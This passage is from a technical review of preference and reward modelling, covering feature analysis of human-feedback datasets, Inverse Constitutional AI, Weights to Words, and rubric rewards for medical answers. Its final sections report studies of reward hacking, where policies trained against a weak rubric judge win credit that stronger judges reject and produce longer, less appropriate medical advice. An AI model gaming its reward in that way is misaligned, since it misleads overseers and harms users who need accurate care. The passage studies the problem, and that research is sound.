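Suppose a developer trains a preference model on LMArena and HH-RLHF combined, and the model can't identify which dataset a harmful request came from. Taking the win rates above at face value, the response that refuses such a request wins 34.5% of comparisons on LMArena and 57% in HH-RLHF. In an equal mixture of these comparisons it wins 45.8%, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is −0.17, a slight preference for complying. Refusals win a majority only if HH-RLHF supplies more than about 69% of the comparisons. The developer's choice of proportions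 would therefore change whether the policy learns to refuse, even if it was made for unrelated reasons, such as performance on a benchmark.

The real features don't match this closely, because LMArena's feature includes refusals of all kinds of requests. Movva and colleagues also did not train models on mixtures, so they have shown that the conflicts exist but not how much harm these conflicts do.

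### Relabelling the refusals

What's In My Human Feedback tests a correction for LMArena. It swaps the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then fine-tunes the 3-billion-parameter Llama preference model on the relabeled data. On RewardBench 2, accuracy on safety prompts rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps. The original score was far below chance, so the data had trained the model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy in the other areas stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

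This is a large effect for 1,000 labels, and relabeling avoids the difficulty of correcting one feature inside a trained network. But the corrected model still gets more than half of the safety prompts wrong. The new labels also record what the developers think people should have chosen on those pairs, rather than what people chose.

Some of the swaps may go too far. The published examples with the highest feature values include clearly unacceptable sexual content, but also a request for a mock interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. A preference model that learns to favour refusing requests like the interview could become too cautious about dark fiction. The researchers did not report a separate test for this, and they did not train a policy. They also did not compare the method with asking a language model to find the unsafe choices directly,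 which might work as well once someone knows to look for them.

The same 1,000 swaps changed the chatbot ranking calculated from the votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, enough to turn an even match into a 66% chance of winning, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A chatbot's position on LMArena therefore depends partly on how often it refuses.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extends this approach with a pipeline that lets developers inspect the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses and decide which ones a model may learn. It reports that interventions on the data and the reward reduce unwanted learning and can strengthen safeguards.

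### Personalizing one feature

Averaging also hides disagreement within a dataset. To measure it, Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment annotator $a$ a separate weight on feature $j$, drawn from a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\, \tau_j^2).$$

A large $\tau_j$ means that people differ a lot. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of lists, with an average weight of −0.37 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.42. No other feature had a $\tau_j$ above 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

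They then tested whether a few examples from an annotator were enough to learn this preference. They fitted a general model on annotators who had rated few conversations. For each of the others, they started from the general model's value and adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. They then predicted the person's remaining choices. With 16 conversations, AUC improved by 1.1%. With only a few conversations, choosing ones whose responses differed strongly in format helped more than choosing at random.

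The gain is small, but adjusting a single named feature lets the developer control what is personalized. The weight annotators gave to sustainability also varied with their politics, so a method that personalized everything could tell people what they already believe. The developer can instead personalize formatting and leave political features alone.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from personalization on the same dataset. Its model adds a personal adjustment to a shared scoring direction. For 200 annotators with a median of 225 pairs each, removing every personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new annotators, learning an adjustment from five pairs made predictions 1.2 points worse. The method does detect strong differences. When the researchers planted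 opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

The two results are compatible if people's differences in this dataset are real but small. Eldagla and colleagues' main model estimates eight numbers per person, while WIMHF adjusts one, which the researchers had chosen because it varied most. That choice probably explains much of WIMHF's advantage with so little data.

### Whether preference models learn these features

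WIMHF describes the comparisons, but a preference model may learn only some of the patterns in them and memorize the rest. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) investigated this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* with a version of WIMHF's autoencoder. They trained a 1-billion-parameter preference model on each of 25 subsets of PRISM and 25 subsets of Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. If the model gives the human choice an average probability of 0.95 when it has trained on the pair and 0.40 when it hasn't, the difference of 0.55 measures how much it memorized that pair.

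In PRISM, the pairs that the model predicted well either way tended to have long, neutral chosen responses that fully complied with the request. The pairs it had to memorize had brief chosen responses, sometimes only one word. This suggests the model learned a general preference for longer answers and then memorized the exceptions. On new pairs it can only apply the general preference, even when people would prefer the short answer.

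In a separate analysis of annotated features and metadata, the strongest predictor of the model's behaviour on PRISM was which of the 21 chatbots wrote each response. Sampling from many chatbots makes more differences in style measurable, but it also lets a preference model learn to recognize the chatbots people liked. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses, the autoencoder's features hardly distinguished memorized pairs from others. Verhoeven and colleagues held out each pair only five times, so their estimates for individual pairs are noisy. Their results are also correlational.

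### Starting from stated reasons

About four in ten of WIMHF's features never get a reliable description, because the method finds numerical patterns first and describes them afterwards. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) starts with the descriptions instead. A language model compares two texts, lists the qualities on which they differ, and states which text has more of each. A second call groups differently worded qualities into shared features. A statistical model then estimates how much of each feature every text has.

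Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the first and second text on feature $k$. The model assumes that

$$P(\text{cited}) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh \Delta) + \gamma_k\big), \qquad P(\text{first wins} \mid \text{cited}) = \sigma(\Delta + b).$$

The function $\log(2\cosh\Delta)$ grows with the size of the difference in either direction, $\gamma_k$ is how readily the language model mentions the feature, and $b$ is the model's bias towards the text it reads first. With $\gamma_k = -2$ and $b = 0.5$, the model mentions the feature 21% of the time when the texts are equal and 50% of the time when $\Delta = 2$. When it mentions the feature for two equal texts, it favours the first one 62% of the time, and fitting $b$ keeps that bias out of the scores. Omitting a feature is also informative, because it suggests that the difference is small.

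The method recovered all 16 features planted in a set of 200 synthetic cover letters. GPT-5.4 recovered 13 when asked to find features in the whole set at once. The researchers also tried to predict which of two replies in a Reddit debate had changed the original poster's mind.

| Predictor | Number of inputs | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Discovered features | 29 | 62.6% |
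| Text embeddings | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Features that GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing the data | 16 | 61.3% |
| Reply length | 1 | 59.3% |

With 800 test pairs, each figure is uncertain by about three points, which is too much to rank the methods. The discovered features are about as accurate as an embedding and much easier to read, but finding them in the data added little accuracy over asking a language model to guess what persuades people.

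Arnaudo and colleagues also adapted the method to explain a language model's judgements. The judge picks the better of two essays and gives its reasons, and the statistical model treats the overall gap between the essays as the sum of their gaps on named features. Four judges from different companies gave nearly the same importance to control of the thesis, but varied by a factor of 2.6 in how much they rewarded control of individual sentences. The total scores ranked essays much as human graders did, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.92.

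Nobody has compared this method directly with WIMHF on human choices between chatbot responses. The method calls a language model for every comparison, so it would be expensive on a large dataset, whereas WIMHF uses language models only to name and check features. The method could find differences that embeddings miss, such as whether an answer is correct, if the language model can recognize them. But its explanations are only as reliable as the reasons the language model gives.

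## Preferences written out as sentences: Inverse Constitutional AI and Weights to Words

Like Arnaudo and colleagues' method, Inverse Constitutional AI and Weights to Words begin with the reasons a language model gives for preferring one text to another. Inverse Constitutional AI compresses a dataset of comparisons into a short list of written rules. Weights to Words turns the reasons into named directions in an embedding, estimates how much each person cares about each one, and lets people correct the estimates.

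### From comparisons to a constitution

In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model chooses between responses by following a list of written principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with people's choices $p_o$ and look for the constitution $c$ that best lets a judge $M$ reproduce them:

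$$\arg\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{such that } |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_M(c)$ denotes the judge's choices when its prompt contains the constitution, and agreement is the share of pairs on which those choices match the original ones. The limit $n$ keeps the list of principles short, and most experiments used five.

Nobody can search through every possible sentence, so the algorithm generates candidates and tests them:

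1. A language model reads one pair, with the preferred response marked, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. One of the two prompts asks for rules that pick out bad responses, which makes the suggestions more varied.
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group rules with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one random rule from each group.
4. For every pair, a language model marks which response each rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply.
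5. The algorithm drops rules that are wrong more often than right, along with rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of pairs they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top $n$.

In one experiment, replacing the testing and filtering steps with a random selection of principles lowered the judge's agreement from 66% to 41%.

### One principle in numbers

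Each principle is measured by its coverage, the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those pairs in which it favours the response people chose. In a search for biases, Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" on 648 human-labelled pairs from AlpacaEval. It applied to 79 pairs (12.2% coverage). It favoured the response people chose in 58 of them (73.4% accuracy) and the rejected one in the other 21, for a net score of 37.

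The table compares it with a principle that favours responses that are "overly lengthy". The net scores follow from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Numbered list: coverage | Accuracy | Net score | Overly lengthy: coverage | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 12.2% | 73.4% | 37 | 80.4% | 52.2% | 23 |
| LMArena | 45.5% | 62.3% | about 570 | 97.1% | 57.1% | about 700 |
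| PRISM | 17.7% | 71.6% | about 570 | 96.9% | 57.7% | about 1,120 |

A principle with high accuracy may still explain very little of a dataset. If a judge followed the list principle wherever it applied on AlpacaEval and guessed everywhere else, it would reproduce only 52.9% of the choices.

Accuracy also doesn't separate the effect of one feature from that of another. WIMHF estimates a feature's effect with answer length held fixed, but a raw accuracy of 73.4% may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that very different constitutions can fit the same data equally well.

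A principle can still be a useful warning of unwanted patterns in the feedback data. Several constitutions for AlpacaEval favoured redundant or overly verbose responses. Labellers probably didn't want redundancy, but a preference model trained on their choices could learn to reward it. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) builds on the method with a toolkit that measures which personality traits feedback data encourages.

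### How much the constitution adds

The simplest test used 30 artificial pairs that reflected arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5 matched 38% of the choices without a constitution and 87% with one.

The third taste was supposed to be green over blue, but both of the published constitutions that name a colour favour blue. The data templates list the preferred option first for the other two tastes but list blue first for this one, so the labels probably favoured blue by mistake. If so, the constitutions revealed a labelling error that the researchers had missed.

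For AlpacaEval, GPT-4o wrote each constitution from 65 pairs, and a judge applied it to 65 new pairs. The researchers repeated the experiment with every label reversed. The table gives the average agreement over six runs, except for the preference model.

| Method | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a constitution | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o with a constitution | 68.5% | 66.4% |
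| GPT-3.5 without a constitution | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 with a constitution | 67.4% | 39.5% |
| Small preference model, fine-tuned on the training pairs | 69.2% | 38.5% |

With the original labels, GPT-4o did slightly better without the constitution. Its 68.5% with the constitution is therefore weak evidence that the five principles capture what people wanted, because GPT-4o's judgments already matched many of their preferences.

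The reversed labels are a better test, and the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with them by almost 40 points. But a principle favouring "incorrect or nonsensical logic" might lead the judge to always choose the worse response. Findeis and colleagues raise this possibility, and reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have agreed with 72.3% of the reversed labels.

Like the compositional preference model, a five-sentence constitution is hard to overfit because it is too short to encode many labels. With 324 training pairs and reversed labels, GPT-4o with a constitution reached 61.5% agreement, while the fine-tuned preference model reached 50.0%. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model trained on much more data might do better.

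A constitution can make spurious features visible, but it does not remove them. A developer who finds a principle favouring redundancy could delete it and use the edited constitution to label new data. The researchers propose this but did not test it, and it might not be enough, because language-model judges often favour long answers even when not told to.

People may also prefer one constitution to another when the choice makes little practical difference. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) extends the method by using the reasons people gave for their choices. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution to one from the original method, but models trained to follow the two constitutions performed about equally well on benchmarks.

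### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

A compositional preference model has a weight for each feature, so anyone can calculate what happens when features conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), who include the original method's first author, argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a constitution is an incomplete explanation because it has no such weights.

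They divide the procedure into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator marks which response each principle favours, and an executor combines those marks into one choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a judge that reads the whole constitution and chooses without showing how it resolves conflicts between principles.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A gives five numbered steps in a chatty tone and mentions that results vary. Response B is a formal paragraph that recommends one method without qualification. Three of the principles tested on AlpacaEval apply:

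| Select the response that... | Accuracy on AlpacaEval | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list format | 73.4% | A |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 58.6% | B |
| uses more formal language | 56.8% | B |

With the same constitution, a majority vote gives B by two to one, while a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, gives A. Weighting each principle by its log odds would also favour A, by 1.01 to 0.62, if the principles were independent. A judge could choose either response, or ignore all three principles because one of the cleaning methods would ruin the carpet.

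Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters using three datasets, six language models and constitutions of 30 principles each. They compared a judge with several executors whose rules anyone can inspect. The refined principles in the table come from an improved procedure described below.

| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
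|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote made the same choice on 73.4% of new pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 53%, so the constitution constrains the result. But more than a quarter of the choices depended on how the principles were combined. The accuracies imply that the judge was right in about 57% of these disagreements, so it adds some useful information that isn't in the vote count.

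Decision trees did worst partly because they are an inefficient way to count votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number $d$ of principles. An endpoint can be labelled A only after more than half of the principles have been tested and favour A, so it covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations. For 29 principles, the minimum is 16,384 endpoints, far too many for a person to read.

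### Refined principles

The refinement procedure, called ICAI+, changes only how the discoverer finds principles. It tries each candidate on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it using pairs on which the principle succeeded and failed. One refined principle is to prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

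Refinement raised the agreement between the judge and the majority vote by 5 points, though each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. It raised the majority vote's accuracy by about 4 points and the judge's by only 1. A developer could therefore replace the judge with the majority vote and lose little accuracy. The drawback is that principles with exceptions are harder to read, and a language model still has to decide which response each principle favours.

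In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to improve the principles in another way, by having personas debate the reasons for a choice.

These experiments also show that written principles can overfit. With the original principles, the majority vote matched 69.5% of the training choices but only 60.7% of new ones. Refinement narrowed this gap from 8.8 to 5.6 points. In one AlpacaEval run, half of the 30 selected principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs, and at least half were right every time they applied. The 30 principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs and 59% on new ones.

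A sentence that fits only two pairs is much like a memorized label, even if it sounds like a general rule. Findeis and colleagues' algorithm guards against this with a 10% coverage threshold, but Clifford and colleagues chose principles by how much they improved the majority vote on the training data.

### When models read the same sentence differently

The annotator can change the result too. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time for original principles and 73% for refined ones. A single model that repeated the task gave the same answer only 81% of the time.

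Clifford and colleagues conclude that a principle's practical meaning depends on the model that applies it. This is partly true, but much of the disagreement between models seems to be noise, since even a single model gives inconsistent answers on about 19% of these judgements. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78–80% of the time on the original principles, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65–67% of the time. The estimates for individual pairs of models are imprecise, but they suggest that better models may disagree less about how to apply a principle.

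Better annotators would not make the list of principles unique, because different models can write different principles that predict choices about equally well. On PRISM, a judge reproduced 65.7% of new choices using DeepSeek v3.1's constitution and 66.0% using GPT-4o-mini's. DeepSeek's principles favoured understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured inviting further discussion and giving practical advice on cash flow. A developer who saw only one list would get a very different impression of what the labellers wanted from a developer who saw only the other.

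### Turning reasons into directions

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use language to name the features and a formula to combine them. They start from the observation that a few choices cannot identify thousands of weights. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume that class sizes or the curriculum mattered and that alphabetical order did not. A standard preference model has no such prior knowledge and may attribute the choice to any difference between the options.

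The method represents each option $a$ by an embedding $\phi(a)$ of 4,096 numbers and finds a few meaningful directions among them:

1. It samples 100 pairs of options, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. A language model gives five reasons why someone might choose each option, which makes 1,000 reasons in total.
3. The model merges these into themes and condenses the themes into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and descriptions of its low and high ends. For films, they include emotional depth and humour intensity.
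4. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a score $s_k(a)$ for each option.
5. A regression finds the direction $v_k$ that best predicts those scores from the embeddings:

$$v_k = \arg\min_{v}\; \sum_a \big(s_k(a) - v^{\top}\phi(a)\big)^2 + \alpha_k \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

None of these steps uses human choices, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI derives its principles from them. The dimensions therefore come from reasons a language model generated for why people might choose something, and people's choices determine only the weights. The compositional preference model also uses choices only to set the weights, but in Weights to Words the features are directions in an embedding, so rating a new option takes no further calls to a judge.

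### Learning from choices and corrections

The directions $v_k$ form the columns of a matrix $V$. For choice $t$, the method subtracts one option's embedding from the other's to get $\delta_t$, then keeps only $u_t = V^{\top}\delta_t$. With ten dimensions, this reduces 4,096 differences to ten. It then estimates a person's weights $\theta$ by

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{t} \log\sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

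where $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The $\lambda$ term keeps the weights small, which also prevents runaway margins. The $\mu$ term pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, a set of preferences that the person has confirmed or corrected.

The interface collects responses for estimating $\bar\theta$ by showing three inferences after each choice, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". In one version, people affirm or remove each inference. In another, they rate it on five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". The method averages the responses for each dimension and rescales the results to match the size of the weights estimated from choices alone.

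The corrections matter most when there are few choices. For a fixed $\bar\theta$ and no choices, the best estimate is $\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\bar\theta$, or 91% of $\bar\theta$ for $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Each choice adds a term to the loss, and together these terms can outweigh the corrections.

### Two experiments with people

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged which action in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well a model trained on 19 of them predicted the remaining one. Each row in the table comes from a different group of about 150 people per experiment.

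| Comparison | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding "affirm or remove" corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding five-level corrections | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains are statistically significant, but the small loss is not. The researchers also simulated participants whose choices followed the model. Named directions predicted 59% of these participants' choices about dilemmas and 65% about films, compared with 52% and 55% for random directions. This suggests that 20 choices are too few for accurate predictions, even when the choices follow the model.

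The random directions are a weak baseline. Ten random directions out of 4,096 contain on average about 0.2% of the variation between options, while the named ones contained about 15%. Principal components, which capture as much variation as possible but have no names, are a stronger baseline. The named directions beat them on dilemmas and did about equally well on films, so using named directions doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. But the researchers did not compare the method with a regularized model that uses the whole embedding, so these results don't show how much it improves on ordinary preference learning.

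The gains from corrections also depend on the value of $\mu$. The table uses values of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation on other participants. With the stronger setting used during the experiments, "affirm or remove" added 1.8 points on dilemmas, and none of the other gains were statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend tuning $\mu$ for each new domain with a pilot study of about 50 people.

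The summaries reduce opacity because people can read an inference about themselves and change it, which immediately changes the estimated weights. Participants consistently preferred summaries that included their corrections. But on films, they clearly preferred summaries with "affirm or remove" corrections even though those corrections did not improve accuracy, so people's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it predicts their choices better.

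The directions' names could also be misleading. The method fitted each film direction in a 4,096-dimensional space using only 100 films. The directions resembled a simple difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring options, with cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.83 across the two experiments. But this check used the same options as the fitting, so it doesn't show whether the "emotional depth" direction would still measure emotional depth in other films.

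### Weaker coverage of chatbot responses

The method has not yet been shown to work for chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to 50 responses but did not test the results on people. Fifteen named dimensions captured 6.2% of the variation between the responses' embeddings, which is 14.4% of what 15 principal components captured. That ratio was 58% for dilemmas and 47% for films. The dimensions also overlapped more for chatbot responses. Their average independence, where 1 means no overlap, was 0.54, compared with 0.88 for dilemmas and 0.84 for films.

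Although coverage is low, the 6.2% could still include much of what people care about. The measure compares responses drawn at random from the whole set, so some of the variation may come from their topics, which a preference model can often ignore.

The list of dimensions is more worrying because it includes conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and sustainability, but nothing about whether a response is correct or safe. This is probably because the prompt tells the language model to avoid general judgements of quality and look for tastes on which people differ. That makes sense for choosing a film, but a preference model limited to these fifteen dimensions could reward accuracy only as far as accurate answers also tend to be, for example, clearer or more practical.

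## Rubric rewards for medical answers

Weights to Words used the same fifteen dimensions for every chatbot response. A rubric instead lists criteria for a single prompt, so it can specify the facts and advice a good answer should contain. A judge, usually a prompted language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is a weighted sum of these marks. Developers use rubrics mainly for open-ended questions, including medical ones, whose answers no program can check.

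### From a checklist to a reward

Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is negative for behaviour to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which runs from 0 to 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a rubric with 32 criteria for answering a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. A response can earn 8 points for noting that the pain followed an accident, 9 for avoiding a single definite diagnosis, 10 for listing urgent warning signs and 7 for describing whiplash or neck strain as common. On these four criteria alone, a response that omits the warning signs but meets the other three still earns 24/34, or 0.71.

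Whoever writes the rubric also sets its weights, so the reward has no parameters fitted to human choices, whereas the compositional preference model has a few. A policy can still exploit the judge, as it can exploit that model's feature extractor.

### Rubrics derived from preference pairs

Human comparisons can still help with writing the criteria. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, derive rubrics from preference pairs in three steps:

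1. A language model analyses each response on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and quotes the passages behind each judgement.
2. A model reads both analyses and writes a short rubric that explains why people preferred one response.
3. A judge compares the two responses using that rubric. If it picks the one people rejected, the researchers discard the rubric.

A smaller model learned to write such rubrics from 3,000 pairs. In one test, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a complete paragraph, while the other is a long, formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, an 8-billion-parameter judge picked the report and praised its depth. When given the generated rubric, which required a complete summary without unrequested headings, the judge picked the paragraph.

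The table compares this method with two scalar preference models. The average covers the original RewardBench, RM-Bench, and RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Preference model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 91.8% | 44.8% | 81.4% |
| Scalar, earlier Skywork, 8B | 92.5% | 89.0% | 46.6% | 79.9% |
| Generated rubrics, 8B judge without fine-tuning | 90.4% | 90.4% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
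| Generated rubrics, fine-tuned 14B judge | 92.8% | 90.9% | 83.4% | 88.3% |

The larger scalar model still scores higher on RewardBench. The rubrics' advantage comes mostly from RM-Bench Hard, where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. The 8B judge averaged 76.4% without any rubric and 79.0% with rubrics written in one step, without first comparing the responses, so most of its gain depends on that comparison. The evaluation did not include the newer Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested, so it doesn't show that rubrics beat the best current scalar models.

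A correct choice also doesn't guarantee a sound reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–30% of judges' correct choices came with flawed critiques. It measured this by similarity to a human's critique, so it may have counted some valid but different reasons as flawed. The filter in step 3 can also let flawed reasons through, because it checks only which response wins.

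The model sees both responses before it writes these rubrics, so it can tailor the criteria to the response it already favours. But reinforcement learning usually needs criteria that suit whatever the policy writes. Liu and colleagues leave policy training to future work, so their results don't show whether the rubrics would still work as rewards when a policy is optimized against them.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

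Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, 12,519 medical prompts, and rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-generated rubrics. They trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in reward had to come from the judging. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

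Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured how many of these credits all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{rejected share} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in a parallel experiment on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise with the weak judge.

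The share of wrongly credited criteria can rise without an increase in errors. If a judge wrongly credits 40 criteria while the policy actually learns to meet 60, the share is 40%. If the policy later learns only 20 new ones, the same number of errors makes up 67%. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence of harm. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall on this measure, but it went on too long.

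The panel is also an imperfect reference. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical experts, its members had agreement scores of 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong judge's run may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only slightly lower, at 76.3, but those responses did not come from a model trained to score well with it.

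### Three ways to credit a missing fact

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three kinds. One rubric criterion illustrates all three. It requires a response to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

| Error | What the judge might accept | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
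| Partial credit | The rise in plasma, without the dilution | 36.0% |
| Reading between the lines | A response that implies the claim but never states it | 34.6% |
| Loose matching | A general remark about blood volume in pregnancy | 29.4% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. That is plausible, but models from a single company explained and sorted all the errors, which could make the two sets look more alike.

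Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so the researchers also looked for a signal in the policy itself that would show when to stop. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those answers fell when they removed the rubric. A small drop means the policy has learned to write such answers without the rubric. This signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's reward peaked only at or near the end of training.

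### When judges without a rubric disagree

Better judging didn't solve everything. On 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated both policies from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
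|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the comparison without a rubric, judges were instructed to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This instruction probably exaggerated the difference. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

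Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward general correctness or the absence of something unwanted. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while its success on the correctness and absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

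When the policy met more of the criteria for including something, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained policy thus seems to make more mistakes largely because it says more. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations and that they did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

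*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different cause: the weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained on medical rubrics and scored in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The reward used neither set. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

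One test prompt is only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that the emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The researchers tried several changes that left the sum in place:

| Policy | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
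| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with important criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
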